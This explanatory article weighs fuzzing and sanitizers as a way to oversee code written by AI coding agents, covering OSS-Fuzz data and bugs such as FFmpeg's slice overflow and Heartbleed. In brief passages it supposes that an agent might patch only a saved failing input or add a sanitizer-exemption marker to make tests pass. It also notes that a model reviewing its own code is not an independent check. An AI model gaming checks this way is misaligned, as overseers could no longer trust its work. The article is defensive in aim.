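# Fuzzing and Dynamic Analysis as Scalable Oversight of AI-Generated Code

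## How much code agents write, and what overseeing it means

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. A person describes the result they want, and the agent drafts the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that is checked before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly report of the biggest code-hosting site, reports that agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026. These made up more than 40% of all pull requests on the site, up from 17% in March.

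People cannot read code closely at that rate. But software engineers have long checked programs by running them and observing their behaviour, which they call dynamic analysis. The best-known method is fuzzing, which runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. A machine can do this continuously without anyone reading the code. Whether it could take over some human oversight is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on which mistakes show up when a program runs.

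The GitHub figure counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub can detect, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. It misses agents that leave no trace, so it is a minimum. It also counts pull requests rather than lines of code, and 40% of pull requests may not be 40% of the code. Agent-started pull requests are more likely to change several files (about 87% do, compared with 79% of the rest). In the year to 30 September 2026, developers merged (accepted into the main code) 1.3 billion pull requests in total, up from 402 million two years earlier. All these figures count activity, as EconoTimes points out in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), and don't measure the quality of the software.

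The share is smaller in critical open-source software. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million such repositories and reports that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025. Part of the gap is timing, since EconoTimes reports that GitHub activity picked up around June. Maintainers of software that many other programs depend on may also be slower to let agents contribute.

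More code also does not mean proportionally more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub across three generations of AI tools. With autonomous agents added to the earlier tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code), but the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the increase at a later stage was only 30%. According to Quartz (2026), the study follows code from writing through review and approval to release, so something along that path limits how much of the extra code becomes finished software. These figures alone do not show that review is the cause.

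Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. It surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished. In the survey, 45% of respondents named the capacity to review code as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but the sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has an interest in that answer. Some of the other answers are harder to attribute to the sponsor. Although 82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58% said they grasp the intent of a change but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, so for them running the code has largely replaced reading it.

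Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding tools, recounts how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. The code was not necessarily bad, but nobody had time to check it.

### Oversight by reading and by running

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people keep judging AI work reliably as its volume or difficulty outgrows what they can check directly. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about work at OpenAI, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. The obvious danger of falling behind is that a serious error reaches users. Trębacz is more frightened by a slower danger, that people stop understanding their own software and subtle failures accumulate undetected.

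The established form of oversight is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change, asks about it, and approves it or sends it back. Trębacz considers review a natural place to add AI help because developers already use and trust it, and OpenAI has an AI reviewer read every pull request in its internal repositories. This adds capacity, but somebody still has to judge whether the reviewer's comments are right. Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that looked wrong before discovering that it was right. At OpenAI the same model also writes and reviews code, so the review is not independent. Trębacz counts this as a risk because the model might write flawed code that its own review fails to catch. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations have agents review the code those agents wrote.

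Dynamic analysis is attractive as a means of oversight mainly because it finds failures that people can reproduce by running the program. If a file makes a program crash, anyone can load the file again and watch it crash, no matter which model wrote the program or found the file.

Static analysis, an older alternative to dynamic analysis, examines code without running it. A static analyser might search for patterns that programmers know to be dangerous, or work out which values a variable could take at a given line. It can check parts of the program that no test has reached. But it usually cannot work out exactly what a large program will do, so it flags some harmless code and misses some real faults. Dynamic analysis observes what the program does when it runs, and a reported failure normally comes with the input that caused it, but it provides evidence only about the inputs that have been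 tried.

Fuzzing is one of several dynamic methods, which people often combine. A sanitizer is code that the compiler adds to a program to detect a certain kind of error, such as reading outside a buffer (a block of memory that holds data), and stop the program when it occurs. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and reports any difference. In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule the output should follow, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs.

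### Every test needs an input and an oracle

These methods differ mostly in how they decide that something has gone wrong. In a 1981 survey of dynamic analysis, quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, William Howden described testing as running a program on sample data and then analysing the output. Howden said the tester needs some external mechanism to check that the output is correct, and called this mechanism a test oracle. It might be a table of right answers, a hand calculation, or just an informal description of what the program is for.

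Machines are good at producing test inputs but much worse at supplying oracles, which determine whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls this the bottleneck of automated testing. A generator can make up a million orders overnight and feed them to a billing program, but it can't determine what the bills should come to.

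Their definitions are deliberately broad. An input, or stimulus, is anything that can change what the program does, including its settings and the contents of its database. An observation can be the output, the state of the database afterwards, the running time, or even the power that the machine consumed. An oracle D takes a sequence *a* of stimuli and observations and returns true (acceptable) or false (not acceptable), and for some sequences it may return nothing at all. Barr and colleagues then imagine a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, and use it to define two virtues:

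- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*): the oracle accepts everything that is correct, and so raises no false alarms.

An oracle that rejects only crashes is close to complete, because a program that is behaving correctly hardly ever crashes. But it is far from sound, because it will always accept a billing program that prints the wrong total and exits normally.

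Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four kinds by where their knowledge of correct behavior comes from. An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that holds for almost any program. Their standard example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer. This is nearly always an error, and one can say so without knowing what the program is for, though there are exceptions, such as a tool built to provoke crashes. Fuzzing has traditionally depended on implicit oracles, which apply to any input and so let the fuzzer try anything.

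A specified oracle comes from a statement of what the program should do, ideally in a formal language. One early system that the survey describes tested stacks, which are data structures where the last item added is the first removed. Its rule was that pushing an item onto a stack that is not full and then popping it off must give back the original stack. A machine can check that rule on any stack, but someone has to write the rule first, and most industrial testing has no formal specification.

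Derived oracles are built from something that already exists, often the previous version of the program. After fixing a bug, engineers rerun the old inputs and compare the new outputs with the old ones. Any difference that the fix doesn't explain is suspect. This method assumes that the old version was right, and it fails when requirements change, because the old outputs are no longer the desired ones. It also can't be used on a program that an agent has just written from scratch, since there is no previous version to compare against.

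The remaining oracle is a human tester, who looks at a page the program has produced and decides whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues treat this as the final source of knowledge when the others run out, and much of the research they cover tries to reduce the effort it takes. Generated inputs can increase that effort. People take longer to judge a program's response to a string of random characters than its response to a familiar name, and in one set of case studies in the survey, they judged faster and more accurately once the generator produced readable strings. Agents open pull requests by the hundred million, and there are not enough human testers to judge the results.

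### An invoice service with four faults

An invented example illustrates the distinction. A small firm asks a coding agent to build an invoice service. Staff enter the items, the service adds the tax and puts the customer's logo at the top, and customers log in to download their invoices. The agent finishes in an afternoon and the demonstration goes well. Nobody reads all of the code, which contains four faults.

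1. The image decoder, a piece of C code that turns an uploaded logo into pixels, can read past the end of its buffer. An image file begins with a header that gives the width and height. The decoder reads as many bytes as the header implies without checking how many the file contains, so a file with a false header makes it carry on into whatever lies next in memory. Programmers call this an over-read.
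2. The tax is sometimes a cent out. The firm's accountant rounds once, on the invoice total, whereas the agent's code rounds the tax on every line and adds up the results. With a 20% tax and three items at $1.02 each, the tax should be $0.61 and the service charges $0.60.
3. The service checks that a customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. Anyone with an account can change the invoice number in the web address and receive another customer's invoice.
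4. The service copies every incoming request into a log, including the access token, a string of characters that proves who the user is. Somebody who can read the log can copy a token and act as that customer for as long as it remains valid.

All four faults would go unnoticed in a demonstration, because in ordinary use the service keeps running and the pages look right. They differ in what someone must know to recognise them as faults. General knowledge about memory is enough for the over-read, but the tax error requires knowing the accountant's rule. The missing ownership check is a logic flaw, meaning code that runs without error but does something its owner did not intend, and only someone who knows which customer may see which invoice can recognise it. It is also an information exposure, a flaw that gives data to someone with no right to it. The tokens in the log are an information exposure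 too, but the customer's page is correct and the tokens are in a file that an ordinary test never opens.

Suppose the firm decides to have machines run the service instead of having people read its code. It would need to know which of these faults the checks would report, how much a day without any reports would reveal about the remaining faults, and whether that information would justify the computing time. It would also need to know how much work would remain for people, who have to set up the tests, state the rules and interpret the failures. If that work grows as fast as the code does, people's time will still limit how much code the firm can check.

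## How fuzzers search for inputs that break a program

Of the four faults in the invoice service, fuzzing is best suited to the over-read in the logo decoder, because an over-read is an error whatever the service is for. The hard part is finding a file that triggers it. The earliest fuzzers relied on luck. In the early 1990s, Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed over 24% of them (described in Kato, Shirai and colleagues, *Raise or Check?*, 2026).

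Random strings rarely get far into an image decoder. Suppose the image format starts with four fixed bytes, and the decoder rejects any file without them. A random file has one chance in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, of passing that check. Modern fuzzers get further by starting from valid files and recording which parts of the program each input executes.

### The coverage-guided loop

Engineers call this coverage-guided fuzzing. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set it out as a short algorithm. On the logo decoder it would go like this:

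1. An engineer supplies some seed inputs, perhaps a dozen ordinary logos. These form the initial corpus, the pool of inputs that the fuzzer works from.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for instance by flipping a bit or adding one to a number.
3. It passes the result to the harness, the small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test.
4. The decoder runs, and extra instructions from the compiler record the edges it takes. An edge is a jump from one basic block (a run of instructions that always execute together) to another.
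5. If the decoder fails, the fuzzer saves the input and reports the failure.
6. If the decoder doesn't fail but the input took an edge that no earlier input had taken, the fuzzer adds the input to the corpus. Otherwise it discards the input.
7. The fuzzer picks another input and repeats the process until its time runs out.

A failure can be a crash, a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code), or a run that takes too long or uses too much memory. Sanitizers detect other failures, including memory errors that would not otherwise crash the program.

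The search is practical because the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new edges. If the decoder checks its four fixed bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte reaches a new edge. The fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it until the second byte is also right. Guessing one byte takes about 256 tries on average, so guessing all four takes about a thousand, not counting tries on other parts of the file. This advantage disappears if the decoder compares all four bytes at once, because a file with three correct bytes then takes the same edges as a file with none. Valid seeds avoid the problem because they already have the right bytes.

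A small change to a valid logo is enough to cause the over-read. A mutation might change only the width in the header, from 100 pixels to 60,000, and the decoder would then read past the end of its buffer.

The fuzzer looks only for failures, so it counts a scrambled logo, or an invoice that is a cent short, as a successful run.

Writing the harness takes more thought than writing the loop. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard harness as a function that receives a string of bytes and its length, and turns them into whatever the program expects. For the logo decoder, that takes a line or two of code. To fuzz the tax calculation, the harness would have to turn the bytes into items, prices and a tax rate, so whoever writes it needs to understand the code it calls.

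Sometimes engineers also have to alter the program. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, an account of audits by the company's Security Lab, recommends removing checksums before fuzzing. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of the file, so almost any mutation makes it wrong, and the program rejects the file before reaching the code the engineer wants to test.

### Retesting every new version

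A fuzzing run tests one version of a program, but an agent may produce another within hours. Continuous fuzzing repeats the test as the code changes. The largest such service is OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run for open-source software since 2016. Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 projects on it in August 2025. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by default, OSS-Fuzz builds the latest version of each project once a day and fuzzes it, typically for about ten minutes.

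When an input makes a program fail, OSS-Fuzz first checks whether it has already reported the same bug. It then reduces the input to the smallest one that still causes the failure, and looks for the change that introduced the bug. It starts with an old version of the program that doesn't fail on the input and a newer one that does, and runs the input on a version halfway between them. The result shows which half contains the change, and OSS-Fuzz keeps halving the range. Searching a thousand changes takes about ten runs, and nobody has to read them. OSS-Fuzz later runs the saved input on new versions to check whether it still causes the failure.

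Ding and Le Goues reprint one such report, on binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. On 10 January 2020, OSS-Fuzz reported an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too big for the space reserved for it) and traced it to changes made from 17 to 19 December. By 11 January, it had confirmed a fix.

This record-keeping is useful for overseeing agents. It links a failure to a small set of changes, and people can check an agent's claim that it fixed the bug by running the program on the saved input again. An agent could write a fix that handles only that input and leaves the underlying mistake in place, but further fuzzing might find another input that triggers it.

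Kato and colleagues point out that continuous fuzzing spreads the search over many short sessions without speeding it up, so a fault that takes a billion executions to find still takes about a billion. They propose running extra sessions on days when the new changes look risky, judging the risk partly by how much of the changed code the regular fuzzing reached. In a simulation with 968 known vulnerabilities, their most efficient strategy needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability it detected, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored the risk estimates.

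### What OSS-Fuzz has found

Five months after launch, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that the fuzzing service covered 47 projects, had found over 1,000 bugs and was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* code repository, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

Most of the bugs stop a program from working rather than give an attacker access to anything. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020. About 52% mainly threatened availability, meaning the program hung, crashed or ran out of memory. Another 23% were integer overflows, failed assertions and similar signs of a mistake in the program's logic. The over-read in the logo decoder would belong to the 14% that mainly threatened to expose data from memory. Writes past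 the end of a buffer, which can let an attacker run their own code, made up 2%.

In 13% of cases, the saved input did not reliably reproduce the failure. These flaky bugs lack the main advantage of dynamic analysis, which is that anyone can see the failure for themselves. Developers had left 86% of them unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs. The true share of flaky failures is probably higher, because OSS-Fuzz ignores failures it can't reproduce unless they occur very often.

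Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of 5 days to detect a bug after it was introduced. The median for timeouts was 32 days, even excluding flaky ones, possibly because coverage often doesn't measure how many times a loop repeats. An input that makes a loop run a million times covers much the same edges as one that makes it run twice, so such coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer towards slow inputs.

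Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) found in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* that OSS-Fuzz bugs had a much longer median lifespan, 324 days, although developers fixed them a median of 2 days after detection. Ding and Le Goues measure from the version where OSS-Fuzz's own search places the bug's arrival. Keller and colleagues instead measure from the commit that most likely introduced the faulty code, which they traced back from each fix. That code may have been there long before anyone fuzzed it. A firm that fuzzes its code from the first day could reasonably hope for a median nearer to 5 days. But both studies' medians cover only bugs that fuzzing eventually found.

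Many bugs seem to be already present when fuzzing begins. Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second found a bug in 20%. By the 26th session the figure had dropped below 5%, and it then stayed at a median of about 2.2% for thousands of sessions.

Fuzzers tended to find new bugs when coverage changed. Coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, but in only 21% of those that found nothing. It also fell more often in sessions that found bugs (28% against 18%), probably because developers had just added a lot of code. When code grows and the harnesses stay the same, the fuzzer tests a shrinking share of the program. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the codebase kept growing over more than 2,000 coverage reports, but the number of lines the fuzzers executed hardly changed. Coding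 agents can add code much faster than mbedtls grew.

The kinds of bugs that fuzzers find also vary with the programming language. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) compared 61,444 bugs from 559 OSS-Fuzz projects in six languages. More than three quarters of the bugs came from C++. In C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, about half of the bugs were failures to manage memory or other resources. In Python, which manages memory automatically, 79% were control-flow problems such as failed assertions and runaway recursion. Rust prevents many memory errors when it compiles the program. Fuzzing still found plenty of bugs in Rust projects, but OSS-Fuzz classed fewer than 10% of them as vulnerabilities, compared with 23% of bugs overall.

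The percentages and detection times below are medians across projects.

| Language | Bugs studied | Failures that reproduce | Changed code that fuzzing reached | Days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5,364 | about 85% | under 10% | 7.0 |
| C++ | 47,128 | about 90% | under 10% | 9.5 |
| Go | 3,180 | about 50% | 30.2% | no data |
| Java | 2,339 | about 85% | under 10% | 2.8 |
| Python | 769 | about 85% | 22.9% | 26.8 |
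| Rust | 2,664 | 98.8% | under 10% | 3.9 |

The column for changed code is the most worrying one for anyone overseeing agents. In the typical C, C++, Java or Rust project, fuzzing reached less than a tenth of newly changed code. If OSS-Fuzz reports nothing the day after an agent's pull request is merged, the fuzzer has probably not executed most of the change. Higher coverage of changed code doesn't guarantee quick detection, since Python had the second-highest coverage and the slowest detection.

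These may also be some of the better-run projects, because Shirai and colleagues left out every project with fewer than ten bugs. They reasoned that finding almost nothing over a long period is more likely due to a bad setup than to good code.

### Code that the fuzzer never reaches

Serious bugs survived years of continuous fuzzing in several projects that GitHub audited. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer, which opens audio and video files on many Linux desktops, for seven years when GitHub's auditor found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, and they covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and coverage of the compression library bzip2 was 93%. GitHub blames part of the problem on false confidence, because developers who enroll a project may feel that Google is protecting it and stop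 paying attention. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them at all.

A partial failure is harder to notice. Görz and colleagues describe how fuzzing of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was ineffective for about a year from the end of 2022. The fuzzing setup could no longer build OpenSSL, which some of curl's harnesses needed, but the process carried on because the other harnesses still built and ran. Across the 342 projects in the study, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. Harnesses that kept building lost only a little coverage on average over several years without an update.

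A harness can contain bugs of its own. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses, which led to 53 proposed fixes. The audit also exposed two bugs in the software under test, one of them a 25-year-old over-read in OpenSSL.

Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu, had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage, much better figures than GStreamer's. But it relies on other libraries to draw fonts and images, and OSS-Fuzz appears to have built several of these without the instructions that record edges. The fuzzer therefore couldn't detect when an input reached new code in one of them, and didn't keep the input. Another library, DjVuLibre, was included in Ubuntu's document viewer by default but missing from the fuzzing build altogether, an omission that a coverage figure for Poppler's own code would not show. GitHub's auditor found a critical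 vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that an attacker could take over a victim's computer by getting them to open one malicious file.

GitHub's researchers enrolled Exiv2, a library that reads and edits image metadata, in OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and the fuzzing uncovered several vulnerabilities. Other people were still finding new ones in 2025. GitHub attributes this to researchers concentrating on decoding, where a program reads a file from a stranger, and neglecting the encoding code that writes files. Websites that convert images or make thumbnails run the encoding code too, often on files that strangers have uploaded.

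### Code that runs without failing

More harnesses would help with all of these cases, and GitHub recommends getting coverage above 90% before trying anything more elaborate. But a fuzzer can execute a faulty line many times without setting off the fault. GitHub illustrates this with a small web server that performs the following calculation:

size = content_length / (4312 − padding)

The person sending the request chooses the padding, and a padding of exactly 4312 makes the server divide by zero and crash. In GitHub's example, the fuzzer had run this function 1,910 times and found nothing. Every run covered the line with the division, so coverage could not guide the fuzzer toward a padding of 4311 over a padding of 7. If the padding is a 32-bit number chosen at random, each run has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting 4312.

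The Hacker News (2024) reported that fuzzing with an AI-written harness had uncovered an error in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said such bugs could survive so long partly because executing every line of a function does not guarantee that it is free of bugs.

A better-known case involves FFmpeg, a library that a large share of the world's video services depend on and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, each a run of small squares called macroblocks. While smoothing the borders between macroblocks, FFmpeg sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring macroblock, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table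 with the slice number for each position in the frame.

Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so its maximum value is 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with that value to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices is a 32-bit integer that FFmpeg does not cap. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so the counter stays far below 65,535.

An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535, the same number that marks an empty position. When FFmpeg decodes a macroblock in that slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up a neighbouring position outside the picture. The entry there is still 65,535, which matches the slice number, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside its buffer.

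According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the bug. The line does no harm with 65,535 slices or fewer, and edge coverage does little to help a fuzzer reach 65,536. Decoding the 300th slice takes much the same path through the program as decoding the 299th, so a fuzzer would normally discard a file whose only new feature was one more slice.

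The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found it in 2026 by a different route. The model read the source code to work out where a fault might be, which suggested the one number worth trying, and then ran the program to confirm that this number caused a failure. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because an attacker would struggle to do much more than crash the program. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model beats fuzzers, but FFmpeg's maintainers accepted the bug as real and fixed it.

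Fuzzers miss other faults because they limit input size and running time to stay fast. The fuzzer AFL, for example, caps inputs at 1 MB, but GitHub cites an integer overflow in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, that needs an input of more than 2 GB. Fuzzers also commonly stop each run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. One bug in Poppler involved a 32-bit counter that recorded how many parts of the program were using a piece of memory. After 2³² increments, the counter returned to zero, and the program could then free memory it was still using. GitHub's demonstration of this bug took 12 hours. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for very large inputs or very slow faults, so it uses other methods, including static analysis and manual code review.

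### Recording more than edges

For faults within those limits, a fuzzer can record more about each run, so that it keeps some of the inputs it would otherwise throw away. Edge coverage, for example, ignores the order in which a program takes its edges. A photo editor's main loop might apply whatever steps a file lists. One file lists a crop and then a rotation, and another lists the rotation first. Both runs go from the main loop to the crop code and back, and to the rotation code and back, so they cover exactly the same edges. If the editor crashes only when it crops an unusually narrow picture that it has already rotated, the fuzzer needs to keep the second file and modify it. But if it has already run the first file, it will discard the second because it covers no new edges.

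Context-sensitive coverage records what the program was doing just before it took an edge. The fuzzer AFL++ offers two versions. One combines each edge with the chain of function calls that led to it. The other combines the current location with the previous few locations, and looking back two steps is enough to tell the two photo files apart. The number of combinations grows quickly, so full coverage is no longer realistic. GitHub regards anything above 60% as very good.

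The division by zero depends on a single number, regardless of order. For this bug, GitHub recommends value coverage, in which the fuzzer also records which range a variable falls into. An engineer can do this by adding a function with a separate branch for each range of padding sizes. Each range then has its own edge, so the fuzzer keeps the first input that lands in it and mutates that input further. Narrow ranges around suspicious values make the fuzzer more likely to reach those exact values. Some tools do part of this automatically. The fuzzer libFuzzer has a setting that can track the numbers used in divisions, which would work here. Tools that track only comparisons would miss the bug because the server never compares the padding with anything.

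Tracking every variable in this way would fill the corpus with inputs that differ only in unimportant numbers. GitHub therefore advises tracking only variables that an outsider controls and that feed into a risky operation, and says that choosing them depends mostly on experience. In FFmpeg, value coverage of the slice counter could have led the fuzzer to keep files with more and more slices. But an engineer would first have had to pick that counter out of all the variables in the decoder, and those files would still have had to fit within the fuzzer's size and time limits.

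## How sanitizers expose memory errors

A fuzzer can trigger the over-read in the logo decoder without detecting it, because reading past the end of a buffer often does no visible harm. The operating system stops a program that accesses memory not allocated to it, but it allocates memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and doesn't track the buffers inside them. If the decoder reads ten bytes too many, those bytes almost certainly lie in a page allocated to the program. They might hold part of another customer's invoice. The decoder turns them into a few odd pixels and continues, and the fuzzer records a successful run.

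AddressSanitizer, the most popular sanitizer for C and C++, stops a program as soon as it attempts a bad read. In *AddressSanitizer*, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues explain how they built it at Google. The compiler inserts a check before each read or write of memory, and a small library replaces the functions that reserve and release memory.

### One shadow byte for every eight bytes

The library keeps a map of the program's memory, which engineers call shadow memory. Each shadow byte describes a group of eight ordinary bytes:

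- 0 means that the program may use all eight.
- A number *k* from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first *k*.
- A negative number means that it may use none of them. Different negative numbers record different reasons, such as memory that the program has already released.

One byte is enough because reserved memory starts at a multiple of eight, so the usable bytes in a group always come first.

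When the program reserves a buffer, the library adds extra space called a red zone on each side and marks it unusable, or "poisons" it. When the program releases the buffer, the library poisons the whole buffer and temporarily prevents its reuse, so that it can also catch a program that uses memory after releasing it.

To find the shadow byte for an address, the inserted code divides the address by eight, rounds down, and adds a fixed offset. For a read or write of *n* bytes, where *n* is 1, 2 or 4, it then stops the program if

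*k* ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + *n* > *k*

where *k* is the value of the shadow byte. A negative *k* always meets this condition. For an eight-byte access the code only has to check that *k* is 0.

In a 13-byte buffer, bytes 0 to 7 fill one group, whose shadow byte is 0. Bytes 8 to 12 are the first five bytes of the next group, so its shadow byte is 5. Reading byte 12 is legal because it is at position 4 in its group, and 4 + 1 is not greater than 5. Byte 13 is at position 5, and 5 + 1 is greater than 5, so reading it stops the program with a report. Without the sanitizer, this read would probably never crash, because memory allocators usually round sizes up and byte 13 would be unused padding.

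AddressSanitizer's error report shows the line that made the bad access and the line that allocated the memory. LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool, explains in its *AddressSanitizer* documentation that the program exits at the first error because its behavior after corrupting memory could be misleading.

AddressSanitizer's checks made the programs in Serebryany and colleagues' benchmarks 73% slower on average and increased their memory use to 3.4 times the original. LLVM now lists a typical slowdown of 2x. Valgrind and Dr. Memory, older tools that did a similar job, slowed the same benchmarks by 20x and 10x, and this difference in speed matters a great deal for fuzzing. Even so, GitHub's auditor prefers to leave AddressSanitizer off until coverage is high, presumably because the fuzzer explores faster without it.

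In its first ten months of regular use on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, AddressSanitizer detected over 300 previously unknown bugs. In 210 of them, the program used memory it had already released. AddressSanitizer also found three bugs in the benchmark programs that Serebryany and colleagues were using to measure its speed.

### Three other sanitizers

Some memory faults stay inside the buffer. Suppose the logo decoder reserves space for 100 rows of pixels and the uploaded file contains only 50. If the decoder never clears the space, the bottom half of the picture consists of whatever the program last stored there. Every read is within bounds, so AddressSanitizer reports nothing. MemorySanitizer tracks which bytes the program has written and reports an error when an unwritten byte affects the program's behaviour, for example by deciding which branch it takes. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*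 warns that every library the program uses must be instrumented too, or the tool may raise false alarms. The tool also has to detect where data leaves the program, and engineers can add an explicit check there if it doesn't detect it.

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for operations whose behavior the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as overflow of signed integers (those that can be negative). LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* describes the slowdown as small. By default, most of its checks print a message and let the program continue, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss the error unless someone sets the option that makes the program exit.

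ThreadSanitizer finds data races, in which two threads (parts of a program running at the same time) use the same piece of memory without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. If two threads of an invoice service both read 1041 as the last invoice number before either updates it, two customers get invoice 1042. Mozilla's *Thread Sanitizer*, written for Firefox developers, says the tool gives no false positives unless the program coordinates its threads by a method the tool doesn't support.

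LLVM's documentation, including LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, gives these typical costs:

| Sanitizer | What it reports | Slowdown | Memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Access outside a buffer or after its release | 2x | Higher, most of all with many small buffers |
| MemorySanitizer | Use of memory the program never filled in | 3x | 2x |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Signed overflow, invalid shifts, null pointers and similar | Small | No figure |
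| ThreadSanitizer | Data races | 5x–15x | 5x–10x |

AddressSanitizer can run together with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but not with the other two sanitizers. *Using Multiple Sanitizers on one program* (Potapenko, 2016) explains that AddressSanitizer pads the program's memory with red zones, the other tools multiply whatever memory the program uses, and the slowdowns add up. A firm that wants to use all four has to build its program at least three times and fuzz each version separately.

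### What AddressSanitizer misses

Red zones surround whole objects, so an overflow from one part of an object into another doesn't touch them. In an example from *Known limitation or intra-object-overflow not working?* (Pusl, 2018), a loop writes an eleventh entry into a list of ten numbers and overwrites the number stored after the list in the same structure. In the invoice service, a customer record might keep the customer's name next to an access token, and code that read past the end of the name would leak the token without triggering a report. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can catch this kind of error if the compiler knows the list's size, which is a good reason to run it alongside AddressSanitizer.

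An access can also jump over the red zone. If a program reserves 100 bytes and then reads byte 500, it may land inside another buffer, where the shadow byte marks the memory as readable. Jelinek (2022), in *missed buffer-overflow in -O0*, closed a GCC bug report about such a case as invalid, because the access fell 36 bytes past the end of its array and a red zone can be 16 bytes or less. AddressSanitizer is more reliable when code runs past the end of a buffer one byte at a time, as the logo decoder does, than when it calculates a position from numbers in the file and accesses it directly.

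Freed memory is eventually reused. By default, the library described by Serebryany and colleagues kept 256 MB of it out of use. If a program allocated and freed more than that before accessing an old buffer, a new buffer might occupy the same memory, and the sanitizer would not report the error.

Code that the compiler never processed, such as a library the firm bought without its source, gets few checks or none. Programmers can also exempt a function with a one-line marker, meant for code that deliberately reads unusual places in memory. A coding agent trying to make a test pass could add the same marker. When Serebryany and colleagues wrote their paper, Chromium had needed the marker only once, so a firm could reasonably have a person review every pull request that adds one.

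### Heartbleed

Most of these errors can crash a program or let an attacker take it over. Some expose information instead. The famous case is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in April 2014. OpenSSL supported a message called a heartbeat, which one computer sends to check that the other is still there. The sender includes a short text and states its length, and the receiver sends the text back.

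OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the data it received. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive roughly 64 KB of whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the server's private key. The server kept running normally, and an administrator would have seen nothing unusual.

AddressSanitizer detects the Heartbleed leak as an out-of-bounds read. OpenSSL kept the incoming message in a buffer of about 17 KB, so copying 64 KB from it runs into the red zone. AddressSanitizer's first version checked only the first and last bytes of a bulk copy, which could both be valid even if the middle was not, but later versions check the whole range. In 2015 the security journalist Hanno Böck rediscovered Heartbleed by fuzzing an old version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, in a setup that required no knowledge of the bug.

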